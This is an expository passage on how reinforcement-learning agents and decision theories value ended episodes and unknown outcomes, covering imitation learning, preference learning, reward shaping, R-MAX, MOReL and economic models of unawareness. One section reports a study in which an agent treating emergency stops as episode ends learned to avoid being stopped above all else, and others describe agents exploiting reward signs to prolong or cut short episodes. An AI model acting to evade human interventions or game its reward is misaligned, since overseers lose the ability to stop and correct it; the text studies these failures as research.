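A designer who writes the rewards by hand can at least see their signs. This is harder when a program learns the rewards from examples. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined a family of methods called adversarial imitation learning. These methods train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. If D is the probability that a step came from the expert, according to the discriminator, the agent gets a higher reward for steps with a higher D. Researchers had used three formulas for this reward, together with an implicit zero after the end of an episode:

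| Reward for a step | Possible signs | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | towards carrying on |
| log D | never positive | towards stopping |
| log D − log(1 − D) | both | towards stopping early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's steps |

The paper's smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each route, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's route but a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step back gets D = 0, because the expert never takes it. With logarithms to base 10, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the step into the goal and 0 for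 the step back.

At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06, so the imitator gets a higher return by taking the detour. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the step from 1 to 2 earned less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. Their program adds absorbing-state steps to every finished run, both the expert's and the agent's, and marks them with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise them. In the example, the expert's route reaches the absorbing state two steps before the detour does, so it has the higher return if the reward in that state is more than about 0.15 per step. A discriminator that can't distinguish the two routes once both have ended would give D = 1/2, and thus a reward of 0.30, which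 is above that threshold.

The remedy also makes the choice of zero point harmless. Adding b to the reward formula raises the reward at every step by b, including steps after the episode ends, so every route gains b/(1 − γ) and the ranking stays the same.

An experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues shows how much the implicit zero can matter. Their agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep hopping without falling. They replaced the discriminator with one that always gave 1/2, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score, and beat a program that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

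In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach for one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators when the absorbing state had a learned reward.

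The full method also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods, but Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this reduction to reusing old experience.

Some researchers still set the sign of the rewards by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that when a robot's episode ends on success, positive rewards would give it a reason to prolong the episode and never complete the task. The fix it describes is to subtract an upper bound on the learned reward from every reward, which makes them all negative.

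This is "normalise, then use zero" with the best possible reward set to 0, so an ended episode has the same value as getting the best possible reward forever. That is sensible if only success can end an episode. But if dropping a fragile part also ended the episode, the robot would have as much reason to drop the part as to succeed.

An agent can also go wrong by ignoring the futures that a failure has cut off. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the futures they have observed. Suppose a shortcut leads to a crash half the time and to the goal in 80 per cent of the other cases. An estimate based only on the runs that survive gives the shortcut an 80 per cent chance of success, but its true chance is 40 per cent. The paper finds this kind of overestimate when failures end episodes, and corrects it by accounting for the share of the future that remains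 after failures. The correction improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. Zero is the right number for a crash here because the agent is estimating a probability, and a crashed robot has no chance of reaching its goal.

### The constant that preferences leave open

Programs can also learn rewards from people's judgements. Typically, people compare two short segments of an agent's behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The usual model is

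P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two segments. If both segments have three steps, adding c to every reward adds 3c to both sums, which cancels. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore can't determine c, however many people make.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this constant can later determine whether ending an episode is desirable. In the example with half a point per step, one function might give +0.5 and another −0.5, and both would explain the human choices equally well. An agent trained on the first would never finish the episode, while an agent trained on the second would hurry to finish it.

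Knox and colleagues also think that people judge segments partly by how good the decisions were, not by rewards alone. They measure this by each action's *advantage*, which is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally, minus the expected return from acting optimally from the start. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. If people judge by advantages, the program learns an advantage function while its designers believe it has learned a reward function.

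With a perfectly learned advantage function, this mistake wouldn't change which policies are best. An agent that acts optimally would collect 0 at every step, and an ended episode is also worth 0, so the agent would have no reason to prolong or shorten the episode. But a learned function contains errors, so the values it gives the best actions may be slightly above or below 0. Without discounting, an agent can then get an unlimited return by repeating any loop of actions that has a positive total and ends in the state where it began. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when continuing would be better.

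One way to determine the constant is to include segments that continue past the end of an episode. Suppose the episode ends after the first step of a three-step segment, and the other two steps are spent in an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Adding c to all ordinary rewards adds c to this segment's total, but 3c to the total of a three-step segment in which the episode doesn't end. People's choices between the two segments therefore contain information about c, much as a gamble involving Dublin helps to determine the traveller's utility for Dublin.

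Knox and colleagues tested this in 30 randomly generated *gridworlds*, small decision problems in which an agent moves between squares. They created segments by taking three random actions from randomly chosen starting squares, then used the advantages under a known reward function to generate artificial preferences between segments. One version of the data included steps in the absorbing state. For the other, they replaced every segment in which the episode ended before the last step with a newly drawn one.

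Including the absorbing state moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0 for every amount of training data (p < 10⁻⁷), though not all of them reached exactly 0. The effect on the agents' performance is less clear because the paper's main text and a figure caption report nearly opposite results. According to the main text, the effect was large when an agent used the learned function as a reward and not noticeable when it picked the action with the highest learned value.

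A larger test gives better evidence that loops matter. Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using a learned function in 1,080 runs across 90 gridworlds and several kinds of training data. They used the sign of the best loop's total and whether the truly best policy ends the episode to predict which method would do better. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

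The usual method of training language models on human preferences treats each reply as a single-step task, so the undetermined constant c is added equally to every reply and does no harm. Making every episode the same length also avoids the problem, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the practice is common. But if a designer used the same learned rewards over a whole conversation, a positive constant would favour longer conversations and a negative one shorter ones.

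Language models can also write reward functions, and the same mistake can appear in them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can make longer runs more attractive. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 per step is worth 20 if collected forever, so a robot that gets 10 points for finishing would do better never to finish. The paper notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone doesn't accumulate this way, though it can still change which runs the agent prefers.

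### Choosing a value for the end

A designer can set the value of an ended episode directly instead of leaving it at zero. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) treat this value as a setting to tune. They aim to make agents that maximise discounted returns choose policies that also have the highest undiscounted total.

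When every step has the same reward r, the critical value is r/(1 − γ), as derived above. Yin and colleagues tested this with two learning algorithms by setting the value of ending an episode just past the critical value. In CartPole, an agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, for up to 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the critical value is 100. When ending the episode was worth 0, the agents learned to balance the pole. When it was worth 100.1, agents trained with one algorithm let the pole fall within ten steps. Those trained with the other lasted for more than 100 steps but still did worse than when ending was worth 0.

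In Acrobot, an agent loses 1 point per step until it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. The agents reached the target when ending the episode was worth 0, but never when it was worth −100.1.

Zero worked well in both of these tasks, so Yin and colleagues also built two problems in which it works badly. In one, the agent earns between 0.1 and 0.2 points for each ordinary step and 20 for the step that ends the episode. Going on forever gives an unlimited undiscounted total, but its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is only 10 to 20, so an agent does better by taking the 20 points at once. The agents learned to carry on when the end was given a sufficiently negative value. The other problem reverses the signs. When the end was worth 0, the agents avoided the one-off loss of 20 points and kept losing small amounts until the time limit. They learned to finish after about 100 steps when the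 end was given a high enough value.

These experiments show that the value assigned to the end of an episode can control an agent's behaviour, but they don't show how good an ending really is. Yin and colleagues judge policies by their total undiscounted reward, which also counts everything after the end as zero. Their adjustment corrects for discounting but is based on the same assumption.

A tuned value also has to change with the reward scale. If every reward r becomes ar + b, the value of the end must change from V to

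a·V + b/(1 − γ)

The extra term is b/(1 − γ) rather than b because the terminal state stands for an infinite series of steps. With γ = 0.99, someone who adds 1 to every reward must add 100, not 1, to the terminal state's value.

There is a related rule for *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to a goal. The standard method gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps, most of these extras cancel, which leaves

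γⁿ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

All policies start in the same state, so the second term can't affect their ranking, but the first term can because it depends on how and when the episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard solution of setting the potential of every absorbing terminal state to 0. Another constant wouldn't work, because γⁿ would make its contribution depend on the length of the episode. Setting the potential to 0 preserves the ranking that the original rewards imply, even if they rank ending the episode wrongly.

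Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every ordinary state. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) use this connection to show that the last step of an episode needs a different adjustment. The potential must return to 0 at the end, so the last step should get an extra c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last step gets an extra 100, which replaces the bonuses that later steps would have earned. They note that earlier work on constant shifts overlooked this requirement, so the shifts it recommended could change the best policy in tasks that end.

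### When a run stops but the task does not

A run can also stop for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a time limit or a person pressing an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from emergency stops. The agent starts with a partly competent policy and has an incentive to stay close to it. It gets −1 whenever a supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise.

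In one test with a simulated lunar lander, Pronovost and colleagues removed the penalty for being stopped, so the agent got 0 whether or not the supervisor stopped it. The original policy should then have stayed the same. But the program treated each stop as the end of an episode, and the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else. Its success rate collapsed.

Their solution is *truncation*, which stops the run but keeps the estimated value of the next state. If e is 1 when the supervisor intervenes, the learning target for that step changes from −e to −e + γ·V(s′). With γ = 0.99 and a next state valued at 50, treating the stop as an ending would lower the target by a further 49.5 points, far more than the intended penalty of 1. It would instead raise the target by 49.5 points if the next state were valued at −50. Truncation is suitable when the task could have continued from the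 next state, but it would be wrong for a crash that destroyed the lander.

In the same paper, an earlier method that only avoids interventions assigns a value of 0 to everything the supervisor tolerates. Hovering and landing both avoid an intervention, so they had the same value, and the method often learned to keep the lander away from the ground. It succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts in one test, and in only 1 per cent when the supervisor reacted 32 steps late. The new method, which also takes the original policy into account, succeeded in 99 per cent in both cases.

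Time limits can also cause trouble if a program treats them as endings. In one of Müller and Kudenko's gridworlds, the agent lost a point for each step, and the shaping gave a large bonus for reaching any terminal state. The program also gave this bonus when an episode ran out of time. Some agents then kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out, instead of looking for the goal.

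### Actions that nobody has tried

The value of an ended episode is permanent unless a designer changes it, because the agent never experiences what comes afterwards. The agent can correct the starting value of an untried action by trying the action, but that starting value affects whether the agent tries it.

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

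Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose all estimates start at the same value Q₀. Müller and Kudenko show that the first update raises an estimate if the reward r is above (1 − γ)·Q₀ and lowers it if r is below. When Q₀ is 0, a positive reward therefore raises the estimate and a negative reward lowers it.

Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates start at 0. It has two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 2 and leave it in the same state, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If it tries the worse action first, that estimate rises to 0.1 while the other stays at 0, so the agent repeats the worse action forever. If both rewards are 3 lower, the worse action gives −2 and its estimate falls to −0.2. The agent then tries the other action, whose estimate is still 0. As both estimates fall, the agent keeps comparing them and eventually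 settles on the better action.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards doesn't change which action is better, and this task never ends, so there is no final state to adjust. The shift only changes how the untried action's zero compares with the other value estimates. In general, adding c to all rewards and starting the estimates at 0 has the same effect on learning as keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −c/(1 − γ). A starting value of zero is therefore optimistic if rewards are negative and pessimistic if they are positive.

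Most practical agents sometimes choose an action at random, so they don't stay stuck forever, but the starting value can still make learning very slow. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid of squares to a goal, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In one version agents gained a point only for reaching the goal, and in the other they lost a point for every step, but the best policy was the same in both. The agents also received shaping rewards that pointed them towards the goal, which included a constant that Müller and Kudenko varied to compensate for different starting values and step rewards. In the first version, agents found the shortest route within 250,000 training steps only if this constant matched the starting value. In the second, only the matching constant could lead to the shortest route in that time, and even then some runs got stuck at squares where episodes had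 timed out.

They also tested agents that estimate values with a neural network. In CartPole, where each step earns 1 point, shifts of 0 or below helped the agents learn, while positive shifts kept their performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where an agent loses 1 point per step until it drives an underpowered car up a hill, the best shift was +1, which cancels the penalty for each step. In theory, none of these shifts changes the best policy. But a positive shift also gives a large one-time reward for ending the episode, which probably explains why the CartPole agents with positive shifts did so badly.

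A neural network has no fixed default value for an untried action. Before training, the networks in these experiments mostly gave values between −1 and 1, but training on some states can also change the estimates for states the agent has never visited. A designer who starts the estimates near zero therefore can't rely on them to stay there.

Using a default only for exploration can limit its influence. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone et al., 2023) leaves non-zero potentials at the end of episodes because they give the agent a lasting hint about where to look for the goal. This can distort the ranking of policies, so the method trains two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards and produces the final policy, which still converges to the best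 one.

### Maximum reward or a penalty for the unknown

Two older algorithms deliberately assign a value to the unknown, and they make opposite choices. R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, starts with a model in which every action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the maximum possible reward forever. The agent plans as if this model were true, so it seeks out unfamiliar actions unless it already knows of something about as good. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the optimistic assumption with what it has observed.

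Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-MAX comes close to the best achievable average reward with high probability. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and with the time a good policy takes to reach its long-run average. In the proof, the agent's plan either does nearly as well as possible in the real environment or has a good chance of leading to something unfamiliar. The second case can't continue indefinitely, because the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar actions. But the guarantee is about average reward over a long period, so a robot could still be destroyed by a single experiment.

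MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for agents that can learn only from a fixed set of recorded data. It trains several models of the environment on the data and treats a combination of state and action as unknown if their predictions of the next state differ too much. When it plans, every unknown combination leads to an absorbing state with a negative reward, −κ, at each step.

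Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in this pessimistic model is at most its true value plus an allowance for errors in the learned model. A plan that does well in the model should therefore do at least about as well in reality. They also bounded how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one, but the bound is weak if the best policy soon reaches situations the data don't cover. Their proof assumes that all rewards lie between −R and R, and sets κ to R.

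To see whether these defaults change with the rewards, suppose that possible rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99. The agent can choose a known action that yields 0.6 per step forever, for a discounted total of 60, or an unknown action. The table gives the unknown action's value and the agent's choice on three reward scales.

| Default for the unknown | Original rewards (known action: 60) | All rewards plus 2 (known action: 260) | All rewards minus 2 (known action: −140) |
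|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, known | 0, known | 0, unknown |
| R-MAX, maximum kept at 1 | 100, unknown | 100, known | 100, unknown |
| R-MAX, maximum updated | 100, unknown | 300, unknown | −100, unknown |
| MOReL, κ kept at 1 | −100, known | −100, known | −100, unknown |
| MOReL, κ = R updated | −100, known | −300, known | −200, known |

R-MAX is affine-equivariant if its designer updates the maximum reward whenever the reward scale changes. The agent then always values unknown states as highly as the best possible outcome. If the designer keeps the old maximum, adding 2 to every reward makes the agent stop exploring, and the guarantee no longer applies.

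With a fixed κ, MOReL fails in the other direction. When all rewards fall by 2, the unknown option becomes more attractive than the known action, although the algorithm is supposed to avoid the unknown. Updating κ restores the guarantee, because −R can never be above the lowest possible reward. The default is still not affine-equivariant, because R is the largest possible absolute value of a reward and doesn't shift by the same amount as the rewards when someone adds a constant.

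The difference matters when an option carries only a small risk of reaching the unknown. Suppose a third action leads straight into the unknown with probability q and otherwise gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever. On the original scale, MOReL selects it over the safe 0.6 per step if q is below about 16 per cent. Adding 2 to all rewards and updating κ lowers this limit to about 5 per cent, while subtracting 2 instead raises it to 33 per cent. If the penalty were always equal to the lowest possible reward, the limit would be 33 per cent on all three scales.

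## People who expect outcomes they cannot yet imagine

R-MAX and MOReL assign the unknown a value that their designers chose, but people usually have their own attitude to surprises. Suppose a patient can take an old medicine, whose effects doctors know well, or a new one that did better in trials. Either may succeed or fail, but the new one might also have a long-term effect that nobody has thought of. The patient can't describe this effect, but she can suspect that there is one, and may therefore take the old medicine.

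Economists call this state of mind *awareness of unawareness*. They represent it by extending the list of possible outcomes with a *catch-all*, which stands for every other outcome. The catch-all needs a utility, as Dublin did, but economists try to derive it from the patient's own preferences instead of stipulating it.

### A consequence called "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, illustrate their model with two such medicines. The model starts with a list of actions, here the two medicines, and a list of known consequences, here success and failure. They then add a consequence x, "none of the above", which may stand for one undiscovered consequence, many, or none.

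Each state of the world specifies the result each medicine would have. With three possible results for each medicine, there are nine states. The table gives illustrative probabilities for a patient who is sure the old medicine will produce no surprises and who treats the two medicines' results as independent.

| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine leads to x |
|---|---|---|---|
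| Old medicine succeeds | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Old medicine fails | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Old medicine leads to x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Karni and Vierø call the four states without x *fully describable*. In the other five, at least one medicine has an unforeseen effect.

The patient has preferences over the medicines and over bets on these states. A bet specifies a consequence for each state, but it may assign x only to the five states in which something unforeseen happens. Otherwise nobody could settle it, because a bookmaker can promise to deliver whatever new consequence turns up but can't deliver "neither success nor failure" when nothing new has happened. The patient therefore never has to consider getting x for certain, which would make little sense when x may not exist.

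Karni and Vierø assume that her preferences over lotteries with such bets as prizes satisfy the usual axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They add four more:

- *Extended indifference*: two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chance of each consequence in each state.
- *Monotonicity*: a better payoff in any state that she considers possible makes the whole bet better, and which payoffs count as better doesn't depend on the state.
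- *Nontriviality*: she isn't indifferent between all the lotteries.
- *Separability*: how she ranks x against the known consequences in the five states with x doesn't depend on what a bet pays in the other four.

The separability axiom is included because no bet can pay x in all nine states. Without it, the utility of x could vary with what a bet pays in the fully describable states.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the patient ranks bets by an expected utility of the form

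EU(f) = Σ π(s)·u(f(s)) + Σ π(s)·u\*(f(s))

Here π(s) is her probability for state s, and f(s) is the consequence of the bet f in that state. The first sum covers the four fully describable states and the second covers the other five. The function u\* gives the known consequences the same utilities as u and adds a utility for x. Each medicine counts as a bet whose consequences are the medicine's possible results, so the new medicine has an expected utility of 0.7·u(success) + 0.2·u(failure) + 0.1·u\*(x).

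### How choices reveal the two numbers

To find the probability of an unforeseen consequence, we can offer the patient a bet that results in success if either medicine leads to x, and in failure otherwise. If she finds this bet exactly as good as a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of success and a 90 per cent chance of failure in every state, her probability for an unforeseen consequence is 0.1. The utility of x doesn't affect her comparison, because neither option gives her x.

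The utility of x comes from the same kind of indifference that gave Bangkok its number. Take two bets that pay the same in the four fully describable states. In the other five, one pays failure, while the other pays success with probability 1/3 and x with probability 2/3. If the patient is indifferent between them, and success has utility 1 and failure 0, then

0 = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × u\*(x)

so u\*(x) = −1/2. For her, an unforeseen effect is worse than failure by half the distance between failure and success.

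This utility is on the same scale as the others. The theorem lets us replace u\* only by a positive affine transformation of it, and that transformation applies to x and to the known consequences alike. If we add 2 to the utilities of success and failure, the same indifference gives 2 = 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × u\*(x), so u\*(x) rises by 2 as well, to 3/2. A stipulated zero stays where it is:

| Utility of x | Success, failure | x | Old medicine | New medicine | Choice |
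|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated zero | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | new |
| Stipulated zero, after adding 2 | 3, 2 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.50 | old |
| From her preferences | 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | new |
| From her preferences, after adding 2 | 3, 2 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.65 | new |

Karni and Vierø write that the utility of x reflects whether someone faces the unknown with fear, excitement or indifference. You can't tell which from the number alone, since the same patient's utility for x can be −1/2 on one scale and 3/2 on another. Karni and Vierø also say that, of two people, the one with the higher utility for x is more excited by the unknown. That comparison makes sense only if both people have the same utilities for the known consequences, measured on the same scale.

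Choices can also show whether someone allows for surprises at all. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, but takes the old one. If she considered only success and failure, she would take the medicine she would rather bet on, so she must think something else could happen. With the probabilities in the table, she would choose this way if her utility for x were below −1 on the original scale.

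The economists Grant and Quiggin proposed a more extreme model of surprises in 2015. As Karni and Vierø describe it, an unfavourable surprise is worse than every ordinary consequence, and any option that could lead to one ranks below every option without surprises. A patient who expected bad surprises from the new medicine would then refuse it, however well it had done in trials. In Karni and Vierø's model, she can instead weigh the risk of a surprise against a better chance of success.

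The meaning of x changes when someone makes a discovery. If doctors find a third possible result, the nine states become sixteen, and x now stands for "none of these three". Karni and Vierø's axioms preserve the relative probabilities of the states that were fully describable before. The probability of further surprises can fall, as it did when explorers reduced the unknown regions of the Earth, or rise, as it did when the discovery of atoms raised new questions. None of the axioms links the utility of the new x to that of the old one, so we would have to measure that utility again.

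### When one unknown looks better than another

A single utility for x also means the patient feels the same about the unforeseen effects of every medicine. Vierø (2022) drops this assumption in *Lost in objective translation*. Unforeseen effects can be welcome. For example, sildenafil became the active ingredient in Viagra after researchers testing it for a different purpose discovered an unexpected side effect.

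In Vierø's main example, a person can choose between two COVID-19 vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. The person expects any unknown effects to be good for Vaccine 1 and bad for Vaccine 2, so she prefers Vaccine 1 to no vaccine, and no vaccine to Vaccine 2. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that she prefers vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse.

A numerical example shows why one utility for x can't fit her choices. Suppose each vaccine gives a 90 per cent chance of staying healthy and a 10 per cent chance of something unforeseen, x, while going without gives an 80 per cent chance of staying healthy and a 20 per cent chance of falling ill. If health has utility 1 and illness 0, a vaccine has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1·u(x) and no vaccine has 0.8. Her choices therefore require the utility of x to be above −1 for Vaccine 1 and below −1 for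 Vaccine 2. Giving both unknowns the same utility repeats the traveller's mistake of giving Dublin and Reykjavik the same default.

Measuring two different unknowns is harder than measuring one. An observer can verify that something new has happened, but not whether it was the good or the bad surprise the person had in mind. Vierø's bets therefore pay only known consequences, and she infers attitudes to the unknown from preferences involving the actions themselves. In her formula, the utility of the unknown can differ between actions and between states. She proved that fixing the utility scale for the known consequences also fixes these utilities. If the two vaccines' unknowns have utilities of 1 and −3, adding 2 to the utilities of health and illness changes the unknowns' utilities to 3 and −1, and the ranking of the three options stays the same.

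The extra freedom makes the theory less useful for prediction. If a patient has one attitude to all unknowns, we can measure it with one medicine and apply it to the next. In Vierø's model, her attitude to the next medicine may be different. Vierø offers a test for whether the simpler model is enough. The test uses two options that lead to the same known consequences in every state except one, where both lead to something unknown. If the person strictly prefers one option, she perceives more than one kind of unknown. We can't tell from her choices how many kinds she perceives, because an unknown of middling quality is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst.

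### What evidence could guide the number

These theorems describe someone who already has an attitude to the unknown, which might be unreasonable. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson ask how a person could sensibly arrive at one. The answer depends largely on what the catch-all means. If it covered every possibility the person has missed, she would have to grasp a complete set of possibilities to know what was left over, and they doubt that anyone can. They instead use a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that she suspects she has left out and may be able to describe later.

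People often use vague ideas similar to this kind of catch-all. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" and judge how likely and how bad it would be, without listing examples such as collisions and swooping magpies. People also choose between staying at home and going to a film festival, even though part of the festival's appeal is the chance of discovering genres they have never heard of.

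Steele and Stefánsson suggest that past experience can guide both the probability and the utility of the catch-all. A person should expect more surprises when a situation is new, when it is more complex than those she has handled well, or when it resembles one that surprised her before. She can estimate the catch-all's utility from how earlier surprises turned out. A policy-maker might give it a negative utility because unforeseen results of major new technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems. However, the record is more mixed than that, since Steele and Stefánsson's own examples of unforeseen results include pocket-sized computers as well as climate change.

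Their main case is solar radiation management, which means putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to combat climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. Suppose a policy-maker prefers it to doing nothing by an average of 1 unit of utility across the possibilities she can describe. She gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and decides against the technology. Then

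0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × D < 0

where D is the utility of using the technology minus the utility of doing nothing if the catch-all comes true. D must therefore be below −9. The catch-all has the same probability under both options in this model, so if she gave it the same utility under both, it would cancel out, like the closed ice-cream shop. To justify her caution, she has to think that the technology would make an unforeseen situation much worse. She can then turn it down and still maximise expected utility.

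This inference requires her to compare the options across possibilities that she can fully describe. If she suspects that every one of them has some further unknown feature, she can't make that comparison. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the method doesn't work in that case.

Steele and Stefánsson also discuss a more basic doubt from the philosopher Laurie Paul, who is sceptical that people can evaluate experiences quite unlike any they have had. She thinks that at most they can go by the value of discovery itself. Karni and Vierø similarly interpret the utility of x as the emotion that the prospect of a discovery evokes. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a general liking for surprises matters more than usual here, as it does at a festival, but they think the evaluation should rest mostly on the same kind of evidence as any other. They seem right about the patient, who cares about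 what an unforeseen effect would do to her body, not only how it feels to be surprised.

A person can check her catch-all utility against her own predictions as well as against evidence about the past. Steele and Stefánsson argue that nobody should hold a preference that she expects to reverse merely because she becomes aware of more possibilities. Suppose someone planning a trip to the beach has considered sun and cloud, but suspects that she has forgotten some other kind of weather. She prefers the beach now, but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she knows what she forgot. She should then be willing to pay now to stop herself from staying at home later, when she will know more. Steele and Stefánsson make an exception for experiences that change a person's fundamental values. This check can expose a catch-all utility that conflicts with her predictions, but it doesn't determine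 what that utility should be.

### Aversion to actions one does not understand

A low utility for the catch-all makes someone avoid options that could have unforeseen results. People may also be wary when they know all the possible results but not what would bring them about. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, give the example of an oil trader. She can imagine only two things that might affect the price of oil, peace and war in the Middle East, and the price could vary widely under either. She also thinks a racehorse called Mighty Monty will win if he has recovered from tendinitis and lose if he hasn't.

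The trader would rather have a bet that pays $100 if Mighty Monty wins than one that pays $100 if oil rises above $110 a barrel. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that a win is more likely than a price above $110. But she would also rather have a bet that pays $100 if Mighty Monty loses than one that pays $100 if oil stays at or below $110, so she must think that a loss is more likely than a price at or below $110. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the probabilities of a win and a loss add up to one, and so do the probabilities of the two oil outcomes.

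Giving the unknown a low utility doesn't help, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Walker and Dietz think the trader may still be reasonable, because she understands the bets on the horse but not the bets on oil. Savage's theory rules out her preferences because it evaluates an option only by what it pays in each state. The dispute is therefore about whether understanding an option can be a reason to choose it, beyond its payoffs.

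To allow for such a reason, Walker and Dietz evaluate an action in two steps. Within each state that the person can describe, she has a probability for every payoff the action might yield. A function φ converts these payoffs into a single sure amount m that she finds equally good:

φ(m) = expected value of φ(payoff) in that state

She then takes the ordinary expected utility of these amounts across the states. If an action has only one possible payoff in a state, m equals that payoff, so φ affects only actions she doesn't fully understand. Walker and Dietz define *ignorance aversion* as always preferring the better understood of two actions with the same expected payoff. They prove that she is ignorance averse exactly when φ is concave, which means it rises less steeply as payoffs get larger.

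They apply this to two ways of reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide: replacing fossil-fuel power plants with wind farms, and pouring iron into the oceans to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. For simplicity, suppose that in some state the wind farms would certainly bring a net benefit of 50, while the iron would bring 0 or 100 with equal probability. If φ is the square root, the iron has an average φ of 5, which corresponds to a sure benefit of 25. The policy-maker therefore prefers the wind farms in that state, although both options have an expected benefit of 50.

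Changing the scale of φ leaves m the same, and changing the scale of the ordinary utility function changes every action's value in the same way, so the ranking doesn't depend on a zero point. But Walker and Dietz assume that every consequence is worth some amount of money within a known range, and that the person has probabilities for these amounts. Their model cannot represent an unimaginable disaster worse than anything in that range. Their theory can describe caution about poorly understood actions, but anyone using it must already know how good or bad the results could be.

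### People who have no preference to measure

In each of these theories, the value of the unknown keeps its meaning when the scale changes because it comes from a preference the person already has, so the theories don't help someone who lacks that preference. Karni and Vierø assume completeness, which means their patient can always compare x with a gamble between success and failure. If she can't say whether an effect she can't describe would be worse than failure, their theorem doesn't apply to her. It also doesn't help someone who has never suspected a surprise. Steele and Stefánsson leave the catch-all out of their general model because such people have no thought for it to represent.

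Making the patient choose doesn't solve the problem. If she takes the new medicine, an observer who knows her probabilities can infer that her utility for x is at least −1. But she might have made the same choice because she counted unforeseen effects as zero without thinking about them, and the observer would then attribute to her an attitude she doesn't have.

Some of the questions may also be impossible to ask, because Karni and Vierø's bets include one that yields success in a state where both medicines fail. Steele and Stefánsson raise this complaint about Savage's theory, which requires preferences between options that the person herself may consider impossible. They use it to defend theories of the unknown, arguing that decision theorists already accept assumptions that no choice could test. That defence is fair, but it doesn't help anyone find out what a particular patient prefers.

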